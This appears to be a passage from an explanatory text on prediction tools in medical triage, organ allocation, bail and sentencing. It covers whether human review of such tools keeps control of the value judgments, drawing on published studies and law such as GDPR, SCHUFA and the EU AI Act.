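The bed raises the 70-year-old's chance of survival by 60 percentage points, more than anyone else's, so a hospital that wants to save the most lives should choose that patient. A hospital that wants to save the most years of life should choose the 30-year-old, because an extra 35% chance of living another 50 years is worth 17.5 years on average, compared with 6 years for the 70-year-old and 5 for the 55-year-old. The 55-year-old is the sickest and will almost certainly die without the bed. The next table shows what would happen if 100 hospitals each faced this choice.

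| Aim | Who gets the bed | Lives saved | Years of life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the most lives | 70-year-old | 60 | 600 |
| Save the most years | 30-year-old | 35 | 1,750 |
| Treat the sickest first | 55-year-old | 20 | 500 |
| Give equal chances | Drawn by lot | About 38 | 950 |

Better predictions would help if the first table were wrong. If the bed gave the 70-year-old only a 40% chance of survival, it would raise that patient's chance by 30 points, and the 30-year-old should get the bed under either of the first two aims. A model that predicted only survival with treatment would mislead a hospital trying to save the most lives, because it would rank the 30-year-old first, at 85%, although half of such patients recover without the bed.

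With perfect foresight, the hospital would never give the bed to someone who would recover without it or die even with it. That might leave only one candidate. But if both the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old needed the bed to survive, the hospital would still have to decide whether 50 more years of life outweigh ten. Some people think they do, partly because the younger patient has had less life so far. Others think both patients have an equal claim to whatever life they have left.

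### Heart tests for the wrong patients

Some triage mistakes have little to do with competing aims. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) examined 246,265 emergency visits to a leading American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors had to decide which patients to test for a blocked heart artery. The definitive test involves putting an instrument into the arteries. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause kidney failure or a stroke, but missing a blockage can kill the patient.

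The researchers trained a model on patients whom doctors had tested, then used it to sort other patients by risk. In the fifth of tested patients with the lowest predicted risk, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life it saved. In the highest-risk fifth, it cost about $46,000. The average was about $90,000, which many health economists would consider acceptable, so someone looking only at the average would miss the waste in testing low-risk patients. Doctors tested only 38% of all the patients whose predicted risk put them in the highest-risk group.

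The doctors might have had good reasons for leaving the others untested, since they could see and talk to their patients. This is the problem of selective labels again, and it was serious here. When the researchers added heart tracings to the model for patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of those patients. So they looked at what had happened to the untested patients instead of relying on predictions for them. Of those with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had a serious heart problem or died within 30 days. Common guidelines recommend considering a test when that risk is above 2%.

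Mullainathan and Obermeyer also compared patients across hospital shifts with different testing rates. High-risk patients who happened to arrive during the shifts with the highest rates were 2.5 percentage points less likely to die in the following year, a reduction of about a third. For patients as a whole, arriving on such a shift made no significant difference to the risk of dying that year.

Telling doctors to test less would not solve the problem. The shifts that tested least did test fewer low-risk patients, but they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3% on the shifts that tested most. New York's stricter judges made a similar mistake when they jailed more people without reliably picking the riskiest. In a cautious simulation of better testing, the hospital would do 47% fewer tests, yet 29% of the tests it did would go to patients doctors currently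 don't test.

The doctors seem to have considered too few facts. The model that best predicted their choices used 49 variables, while the one that best predicted test results used 224. The doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain, the best-known symptom of a heart attack.

Calling a test wasteful requires a value judgment about how much a year of life is worth, and the study used $150,000. But few people would defend testing one group at $1.35 million per year of life while leaving patients untested in another where the figure is $46,000. The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients, although those records were less detailed. This is about as strong as the case for prediction in medicine gets, because doctors and patients mostly agree on the aim, and doctors test too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. The evidence comes from patients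 whom some shifts would test and others would not, so it can't show whether testing would help people whom no shift would test.

### Predicting cost instead of need

A model can also make triage worse by predicting the wrong thing accurately. Many American hospitals use commercial algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used, with data on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital.

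The algorithm was built to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the highest 5% of scores, that care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the score where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes.

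The reason is that the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. All the patients had insurance, but some Black patients may have lacked transport or time off work, or distrusted doctors, and some doctors may have treated Black patients differently. Whatever the cause, a more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the gap in spending.

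Obermeyer and colleagues used a simulation to measure the effect on selection. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. The share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No hospital could fully achieve this result, because the simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded later. The researchers therefore trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target. The table shows the 3% of patients with the highest scores under each model.

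| Target | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own target, but the differences in performance were modest compared with the difference in who got help. A hospital that judged the models by how well they predicted cost would have picked the one trained to predict cost.

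The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They did not have to change the rest of the method or use race as an input.

Doctors corrected little of the problem when they chose patients with the algorithm's help. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Picking people at random from those with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, and picking those with the worst predicted health would have made it 26.9%.

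Changing the target fixed an error only if the programme was meant to help the sickest people. A hospital that mainly wanted to save money could defend predicting cost, although the evidence that such programmes reduce total costs is weak. The second target suits a hospital that wants to prevent emergencies. Choosing any of the three targets also means assuming that patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care, because the scores predict a patient's risk and not the effect of the care.

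### How the UK shares out livers

NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ allocation in the UK, counted 781 people on the liver waiting list in its report for 2024–25. Until March 2018, it offered each donated liver to a nearby transplant centre, where doctors generally chose the patient in greatest need. Since then, an algorithm has matched livers from donors who died through brain injury, about half the total, to named patients across the country. Separate rules apply to children and to people whose liver has suddenly failed.

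The patient charity British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) asked patients for their views on the scheme. The charity explained that the NHS had considered three aims. Offering livers by need would put the sickest patients first. Offering them by utility would favour whoever would live longest after a transplant. Offering them by benefit would favour the person whose life the transplant would extend most. All three matter, according to the British Liver Trust, but "they would each pick a different person". The NHS chose benefit. (The American system for lungs combines several aims with explicit weights.)

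The result is the Transplant Benefit Score. In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe the two statistical models behind it. One predicts how long a patient would survive on the waiting list, and the other predicts how long the patient would survive after a transplant. Both predictions cover only five years. The score depends on the difference between them and on the donor's age and health, so a patient's score changes with each liver. Each liver is offered to the patient with the highest score for it.

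The five-year limit matters most for young patients, who may have decades to gain. The figures below are invented, and the predictions are again exactly right.

| Patient | Years lived out of the next five, without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain within five years | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30-year-old | 3.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 26 |
| 62-year-old | 2.0 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 12 |

The 62-year-old gets the liver, although the 30-year-old would gain more than twice as many years from it. A successful transplant can't add more than five years to anybody's score, so patients' scores differ mainly by how soon they would die without one. The five-year limit may therefore make the score closer to a measure of need than its name suggests. Patients can join the list only if they will probably live at least five years after a transplant, which makes their post-transplant predictions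 even more similar.

Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that after the scheme began, liver allocation shifted from younger to older patients, death rates became equal across age groups, and fewer people died after a short time on the list. Older patients gained some of the protection that younger ones had previously had.

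More accurate five-year predictions would leave the 30-year-old in second place. Longer-range predictions could change the order, but doctors find it hard to predict survival after a transplant even over a few years. The problem is therefore partly technical and partly a dispute about age. Counting every future year would shift livers back towards younger patients, but someone who thinks a 62-year-old's next five years matter as much as a 30-year-old's might prefer the present five-year limit.

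On its *National Liver Offering Scheme* page, NHS Blood and Transplant promised at launch that the scheme would bring more years of life from each liver and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The results since then are mixed. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* (October 2025), between 10% and 11% of patients used to die or become too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Under the scheme, the yearly figure has ranged from 6% to 12%. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly. The pandemic disrupted several of those years, and there is no comparison group to show what would have happened under the old rules. First-year survival also doesn't show whether the livers now produce more years of life in total.

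In October 2022, the organisation re-estimated the score's models with newer data. In simulations of the update, more people with liver cancer came top of the list, which NHS Blood and Transplant described as more equitable. People can also overrule the statistics. In May 2023, after discussion among the doctors who oversee the scheme, the organisation stopped counting whether a patient was already in hospital, although this had been a statistically significant predictor.

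A full review followed. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of charities asked in April 2025 for independent experts to check the calculation and for the organisation to share it openly. PSC Support represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a bile duct disease for which a transplant is the only lifesaving treatment. It says these patients wait longer than others and that the score doesn't reflect how much the disease affects them. In *NLOS*, its response to the review committee, PSC Support endorsed the recommendations meant to reduce this disadvantage.

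Manas (2025) announced in the *Medical Director Bulletin* in December that the committee had finished and that work on implementing its conclusions would begin. Ian Rowe, a co-author of the study on age, is one of the two people leading that work.

### Ventilator plans in the pandemic

The liver scheme had been monitored for years when the review began, but in early 2020, American states that feared running out of ventilators had to rely on rationing plans that few hospitals had ever used. Many of the plans ranked patients by the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives up to four points for problems in each of six organ systems. Patients with fewer points were expected to have a better chance of survival, so the plans gave them higher priority. Some plans also gave lower priority to people whose other illnesses were likely to shorten their lives.

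Disability groups complained to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services. One complaint concerned a 2010 Alabama plan that allowed hospitals to deny ventilators to people with severe intellectual disabilities. Alabama withdrew the plan in April 2020, and several other states revised theirs.

Some of the objections were about mistakes in prediction. SOFA's measure of brain function depends partly on whether the patient can speak. Someone who has never been able to speak because of cerebral palsy can therefore look closer to death than they are. Staff can correct this by comparing each patient's current condition with their usual one.

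Other objections would remain even if every prediction were right. Suppose a disability reduces a patient's remaining life from 40 years to 15. A hospital trying to save the most years would rank this patient below someone without the disability who had the same chance of surviving the infection, and more accurate predictions would only make that ranking more reliable. Disability advocates argue that this treats disabled people's lives as worth less. Defenders of counting years reply that the hospital applies the same measure to everybody. Some revised plans avoided much of this conflict by considering only short-term survival. Under those plans, though, a patient likely to die of cancer within two years could get the same priority as one with 40 years to live.

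The dispute over race has the same two parts. SOFA's kidney points depend on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly. Chronic kidney disease is more common among Black Americans, so some Black patients would lose priority because of a long-standing condition that counts the same as sudden organ failure in the score. Researchers later compared SOFA with American hospital records and found that it overestimated deaths among Black patients relative to white patients.

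Recalibrating the score could correct that overestimate. It would not help a Black patient whose chance of survival really was lower, perhaps after years of poor medical care. Giving the ventilator to a patient with a better chance would save more lives on average, but it would compound the first patient's earlier disadvantage. As with equal error rates in bail, a model could estimate how many more people would die if hospitals avoided this, but it could not determine whether to accept those deaths.

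### Ranking when there is little to share

In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare the effects of two ways to prioritize people when a public service has far too little for everyone who needs it. Under strict ranking, the service helps everyone in the top category before anyone in the next, while under weighted shares it reserves part of the supply for each category. They assume that everyone is in the correct category and that nobody discriminates within a category, so the differences they find come from the method.

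In a small example, a service uses risk scores to strictly rank 100 people from each of two groups, X and Y. The top category contains eight people from X and two from Y, and the next contains 22 from X and 28 from Y. With 60 places, the service helps 30 people from each group. If budget cuts reduce this to ten places, it helps eight from X and two from Y. People in X are then four times as likely as people in Y to get help, although nobody has changed the ranking or made an error.

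Moon and Guha apply the idea to shelter data from a large North American city, in a scenario where families get priority over single adults for permanent housing. Refugees in the shelters are more likely than other residents to be in families. If there were homes for 5% of the shelter population, about 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of other residents would get one. An official might consider this gap of about one percentage point negligible, while a resident who is not a refugee might see that refugees have a 26% better chance. Reserving 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults would reduce that advantage to 13%.

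Moon and Guha argue that people waiting for help are more likely to notice the relative gap, so ranking can deepen resentment between groups. This is plausible, but they base it on earlier research on homelessness and did not ask the shelter residents. A relative gap also isn't necessarily unfair. If families with children suffer more in shelters, a service might reasonably house them first even though this favours refugees. The model also covers only one round of allocation, so it leaves out people who miss a place this month and get one the next.

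The argument is more convincing as a warning about budgets. Officials often adopt ranking tools to make limited money go further, and a more accurate tool may well direct help to people who need it more. But as the supply of help shrinks, more people with serious needs fall below the cut-off, and more accurate ranking can't create help for them.

Lotteries and waiting lists avoid ranking people by need or worth, but they also let someone with a mild problem go ahead of someone in danger, which Moon and Guha acknowledge many people would find unacceptable. A service can combine these methods with a score. The UK liver scheme ranks most patients by predicted benefit, but it randomly selects about 10% of the livers it offers to named patients and sends them to a separate group with less common conditions that the score doesn't suit. Within that group, priority depends on waiting time.

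## Does a human with the final say keep control of the values?

Most of the tools described so far leave the decision to a judge, doctor or hotline worker, so as to combine a machine's predictions with human values. This works only partly. People do override scores, sometimes to act on a value that the tool leaves out. But in a large study of bail judges, most judges who overrode a tool predicted worse than it did. Other research suggests that scores and recommendations also change how people weigh risk.

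### Values, private information and noise

When a judge releases someone whom a tool recommends jailing, the override may express a value, if the judge thinks needless detention is worse than the tool's designers thought. It may reflect private information that the tool leaves out, such as that the defendant has just started drug treatment. Or it may be noise, if the judge released the defendant because of a good mood that morning.

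*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) built on the New York bail study to separate some of these reasons. It compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. If a judge disagrees with the tool only about the threshold, the people released will miss court or be arrested exactly as often as the same number of people with the lowest risk scores. If they do so less often, the judge knows something useful; if more often, the judge either ranked people less accurately than the tool or was pursuing some other aim.

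### Bail judges who overrule a tool

The three economists applied this test to 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the tool's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

To deal with selective labels, the economists used the fact that cases reach judges almost at random. Some judges release nearly everyone with a low score, so their records show how almost the whole low-scoring group behaves. The economists extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if judges released everyone.

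They estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the tool would have done at the same release rate, and that 10% did better. They also estimate, with a wide margin of error, that 69% of the judges did worse than random selection would have. The table converts the average results into rough numbers per 1,000 defendants, of whom the judges jailed about 170.

| How the court chooses 170 people to jail | Released defendants who miss court or are arrested |
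|---|---|
| The judges' decisions | 132 |
| At random | 122 |
| The tool's ranking | 112 |

If the court had jailed nobody, there would have been about 147 cases of misconduct. The judges jailed 170 people and prevented about 15 of those cases, while the tool could have prevented about 35.

Some of the disagreement was about values. The judges' release rates ranged from just over 70% to more than 95%, so they were applying very different thresholds. This doesn't count against them in the test. Each judge kept control of the threshold, but similar defendants then had their cases decided under different weightings of values.

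Noise seems to explain much of the rest. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, the less accurate judges became much more likely to jail low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable improvement in results. They also gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address.

The more accurate judges overrode the tool about as often as the less accurate ones, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, but they made better use of information the tool didn't use. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether a defendant could afford bail. The less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

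Noise is a more likely explanation than mercy for why most of the other 90% of judges did worse than the tool, although the test would record mercy as poor prediction too. The law in this city allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, but they may still care about other things. Angelova and colleagues checked for several such motives, though they couldn't rule out every one. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the tool. About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants more equally than the tool would have, but the judges who predicted better also tended to be fairer, so the others weren't sacrificing accuracy for racial equality.

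Letting only the best judges override the tool would require identifying them, which is difficult. Experience, politics and a law degree didn't predict who would do well, though former police officers were less likely to. Judges' past results helped predict their later ones, but the estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to rely on.

### Mercy for young offenders

Virginia provides a clearer example of overrides that express a value. In the early 2000s, its courts began using a risk score to decide which people convicted of nonviolent felonies could avoid prison or jail. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges paid attention to the score, because offenders who just qualified for a recommendation of an alternative punishment got sentences about 23% shorter than those who just missed it. Even so, judges followed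 fewer than half of these recommendations.

Virginia judges were especially likely to depart from the risk score's recommendations when sentencing young people. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so young offenders get high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people seem less to blame. After Virginia adopted the score, young offenders' chance of going to prison or jail rose by 4 percentage points relative to that of older offenders. It would have risen by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation.

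*Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth* points out that a risk score can hide this conflict. A judge who sees only "high risk" may not realise that much of the risk comes from the offender's age, and so may count youth against the offender without considering it as a reason for mercy.

Virginia's judges mostly avoided that mistake, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the score reduced reoffending, partly because judges were unwilling to use one of its most informative facts. In the version published in 2024, they report simulations in which following the tool strictly would have put fewer people behind bars overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate study of more than 50,000 Virginia convictions, in which offenders spent markedly less time in jail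 when judges relied on the tool. Stevenson and Doleac also found shorter sentences for people with low scores, but longer ones for people with high scores.

In the courts where the score had the most influence, judges were more likely to use their discretion to be lenient toward white offenders with high scores than toward Black offenders with the same scores. The Tulane study also found signs of discrimination against Black offenders.

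Judges were systematically lenient towards young people, so Virginia could write that leniency into the recommendations, for example by setting a higher threshold for offenders under 23. That would protect a 19-year-old facing an unusually strict judge. But the designers would need to know that judges held this value, and the pattern of overrides is good evidence of it.

### Recommendations and blame

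A judge who usually follows a recommendation is also following the threshold somebody chose for it. Kentucky shows how much influence that choice can have. Before June 2011, its judges could see whether the state's tool rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. A new law then recommended releasing low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. The scores did not change, and a judge could depart from the recommendation by saying a few words.

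Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the recommendation alone made judges 30% to 40% more likely to release people close to the high-risk line without money bail. Albright adjusted for the fact that some judges had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to look. Albright also checked people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a tool. Their rate of release without money bail also rose, by about 15 percentage points.

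The recommendation gave judges almost no new information about risk, so something else must have changed their decisions. Albright argues that the recommendation changed them by reducing the blame judges would face. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility with the people who wrote it. In slides on the study, Albright adds that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score.

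Fear of blame can also push judges towards detention. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the three economists who studied overrides, reports that in the period just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct hardly changed. Such a brief shift seems unlikely to reflect a considered change in how much the judges valued liberty.

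Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they wanted to make anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges cited scores selectively at pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge may cite a high score but not mention a low one. The judge then controls the outcome, but the public gets a misleading account of the reasons for it.

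### When a score changes the weighing

A score can also influence decisions more subtly, by drawing attention to risk. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an online experiment in which 2,140 members of the public made simulated government decisions. Seeing a risk assessment led participants to give risk more weight in their choices, apart from any improvement in their predictions.

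Suppose someone would normally jail a defendant only if the risk of rearrest were above 50%, which implies that they consider a needless detention as bad as a missed rearrest. If repeatedly seeing risk scores lowers their threshold to 33%, their decisions now imply that a needless detention is only half as bad. Nobody argued for the change, and the person may not notice it. The participants were not judges and no real defendant's liberty was at stake, so the effect in court could be smaller. But *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites simulated sentencing and bail decisions in which judges and law students also gave more weight to risk after seeing a score.

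Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that experienced staff disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. In such an office, very high or very low scores are the most likely to affect how staff weigh a family's case.

### Why human–AI teams fall short

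In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled more than 100 experiments and found that, on average, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combinations did better than the human alone when the human was the better of the two, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

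*AutoAnalysis* (2026) updates this work by using AI agents to find new studies and extract their results. By October 2026, it estimated the gap at 0.35 standard deviations. The margins of error of the two estimates overlap, so the gap may not have grown. A team that does worse than its better member would alone can still do better than a person working alone.

People may trust a system too little or too much. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) gives an example of too little trust, from an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right 55.5% of the time. With advice from a system that was right 86% of the time, they were right 53.9% of the time, because they usually stuck to their first answer when the system gave a different one. In another experiment, 181 professional recruiters judged job candidates with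 an AI's help. Those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort.

This is a serious problem for the usual compromise, in which institutions adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. In the Wisconsin bail trial, showing a judge the score made no significant difference to errors, which is consistent with that worry. However, these studies mostly score people against a known right answer. This scoring can show that human overrides make predictions worse, but it gives a judge no credit for deciding that a small risk was worth taking.

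### What the law requires

Many laws nonetheless rely on a human to make automated decisions acceptable. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or to which the person has explicitly consented. In those cases, the person can still give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in.

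A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice limited a related loophole in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a low score to a loan applicant, and the lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could get no explanation, because the agency would deny making the decision and the lender wouldn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

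Under the ruling, what determines the outcome matters as well as who formally makes the decision. The ruling doesn't settle how much influence is too much. It clearly covers a lender that refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, but it is less clear what should happen when a score changes a minority of decisions.

American courts have relied more on the judge's discretion. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing if the scores did not determine the sentence and came with warnings about the tool. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that this reasoning is circular. A score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no point in using one that may not change any.

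Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on them, and ignore or reverse their outputs. These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the Act's high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

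### Can oversight excuse a bad tool?

Green thinks rules requiring human oversight can do harm. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on government algorithms. Twenty restricted fully automated decisions, 14 stressed human discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful", without defining the word precisely. He argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. People often override good advice from algorithms and follow bad advice, training reduces over-reliance but doesn't eliminate it, and explanations can make people trust a system even when it is wrong.

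If oversight doesn't work, requiring it can make a flawed tool look safe. It also shifts blame from the leaders who chose the tool to the staff who use it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed poor detective work and the department disciplined the officers involved. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it. Requiring oversight lets an agency take credit for the algorithm when things go well and blame its staff when they don't.

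Green would instead require an agency to justify a tool in writing before using it, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and to get public approval. He says officials who wouldn't trust a tool without frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it.

Defenders of discretion can accept this and still want a person to have the final say. No designer can anticipate every circumstance, and someone has to notice when a father is caring for a dying child or when a record belongs to a different person with the same name. The judge in Jonathan Mercedes's case spotted a charge that should not have raised his scores. Green acknowledges that the Allegheny County child welfare workers studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* overrode many of their tool's errors. A person can also be made to give reasons, answer questions on appeal and take responsibility.

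Buijsman proposes a middle position, in which people may use an opaque system as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to it. They should not merely check the system's answers, because people do this badly and may be unable to explain the result. A doctor might instead make a diagnosis first and then use the system to look for anything the diagnosis missed.

These arguments support discretion that others can check. A court could require judges who override a risk score to say whether they disagree with its estimate or accept the risk anyway. The court could then compare claims about the risk with what later happens. "He is 19 and deserves another chance" is a claim about values, which an appeal court or a legislature can debate. Judges might not always give their real reasons, but the record would show which values they were willing to defend in public.

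Many people want a human to decide. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked 777 Americans how acceptable they found human and automated decisions. Each person considered one of four situations.

| Decision | Found human decisions acceptable | Found automated decisions acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 76% | 44% |
| Mortgages | 73% | 46% |
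| Prison sentences | 46% | 33% |
| Health insurance | 49% | 48% |

The preference for humans was statistically significant in every case except insurance. Participants said people could understand someone's circumstances and show compassion, though they also worried about human bias and moods. Fewer than half found human decisions acceptable in sentencing, so that result is weak support for judges. The survey compared people with machines, so it can't show whether the public would be satisfied with a person who usually approves what a machine recommends.

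### Loosening oversight in stages

Human approval of each decision can also be temporary. In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews each prescription after the AI issues it. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026).

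This ties the AI's authority to its record, which is closer to what Green wants than a permanent rule that a human must approve everything. But the record will be short. The true rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 3% after 100 prescriptions without one, and about 0.6% after 500. A clean record would also be weaker evidence if the physicians had become used to approving whatever they saw.

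Those numbers are easier to accept for acne than for bail, because the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and a patient can stop using a cream that causes a rash. The people who wrote the list made the most important value judgment before the first patient applied, when they ruled out drugs with more serious side effects. As the checks loosen, the physician gives up the final say over each prescription, but the AI still cannot add a stronger drug to the list.

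## Could an AI system be trusted to weigh the values too?

In most of the arrangements described so far, people choose how much each harm counts, even if a machine does everything else. The first argument for delegating that choice too is that people apply their own values inconsistently. Suppose a judge thinks a needless detention is half as bad as a missed rearrest, which implies jailing people only if their risk of rearrest is above 33%. In a bad mood, the judge jails a man with a 25% risk, and in a good mood, releases a man with a 40% risk. A system that applied the 33% threshold every time would have served the judge's values better, by releasing the first man and jailing the second. One man would still be in jail, but the chance of a rearrest would fall from 40% to 25%, and the chance that the detention was needless from 75% to 60%.

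Judges also differ from one another, and Angelova and colleagues found a wide range in their release rates. With a system that used a single weighting, a defendant's release would no longer depend on which judge heard the case. Consistency is one reason formulas tend to predict better than clinicians, as Meehl found, and it might make them better at weighing values too.

The system would have to get its values from somewhere. Its designers could infer them from past decisions, ask people what they value, or give each case to a general-purpose language model and ask for a verdict.

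### Inferring values from past decisions

To infer a judge's values, developers collect the judge's past cases, estimate the risk in each, and find the risk level at which the judge switches from release to jail. They can then convert that threshold, *t*, into a loss ratio of *t*/(1 − *t*).

This works only if the judge estimated the risks correctly. Suppose a judge releases a man whose true risk is 40%.

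| What the judge thought the risk was | Loss ratio implied by releasing him |
|---|---|
| 40% | At least 2/3 |
| 10% | At least 1/9 |

The decision is the same in both rows, so we can't tell from it whether the judge puts an unusually high value on liberty or misjudged the man. Collecting more cases may not help. A judge who estimates every risk correctly and switches at 40% makes the same decisions as one who thinks every risk is a quarter of its true size and switches at 10%. A system trained on the second judge's decisions would treat the mistake as a value and repeat it.

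Researchers can make progress by adding assumptions. Rambachan's test, for example, can detect some mistakes if we assume that a judge has no reason to value the liberty of two groups differently. A court could also show judges accurate risk scores before they decide, so that developers would know what the judges believed about the risk. But that assumes the judges trust the scores, and Green and Chen found that seeing a score can make people give more weight to risk.

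The study of heart tests shows how much these assumptions matter. The doctors probably misjudged who was at risk. Taken at face value, though, their choices suggest that they valued a year of life at over $1 million in low-risk patients and at far less in the high-risk patients they left untested. We find that reading much less plausible only because we already believe a year of life is worth about the same in both groups, and the record of the doctors' decisions doesn't contain that belief.

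### Asking people what they value

A survey can avoid this confusion by telling people the facts and asking only for the value judgment. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, DeVita describes such a plan by Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg, which uses kidney transplants as its example. Researchers first ask people which facts about patients should affect who gets a kidney. Medical compatibility, age and time on the waiting list count as relevant, while race, gender and religion do not. The researchers then remove bias from the answers, add ethical rules that the system must follow, and train it on people's judgments. The system combines what it has learned with the medical facts of real cases.

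People's choices between imaginary patients can show how much weight they give to different factors. Suppose people split evenly when one patient is ten years younger and the other has waited three years longer. Ten years of age then count about as much as three years of waiting, and a system could apply that rate to other patients. Stevenson and Mayson's survey on jail and crime did something similar for bail.

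Removing bias is the difficult step, because someone has to decide which answers are biased. That is easy for race, but DeVita notes that other factors, such as a history of alcohol abuse or violent crime, are controversial. If most respondents would put heavy drinkers last, the researchers can't tell from the survey whether this is a prejudice to correct or a value to respect, so they have to decide themselves.

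DeVita objects that moral understanding comes from living among other people, which an AI cannot do. DeVita imagines an emergency room after a large car accident, where doctors must keep revising both their medical assessments and their view of what they owe each patient, and thinks this is too complex to compute. That seems too confident. Microsoft's diagnostic system outperformed generalist physicians in cases where it had to gather the facts step by step, although a diagnosis has a correct answer to train on.

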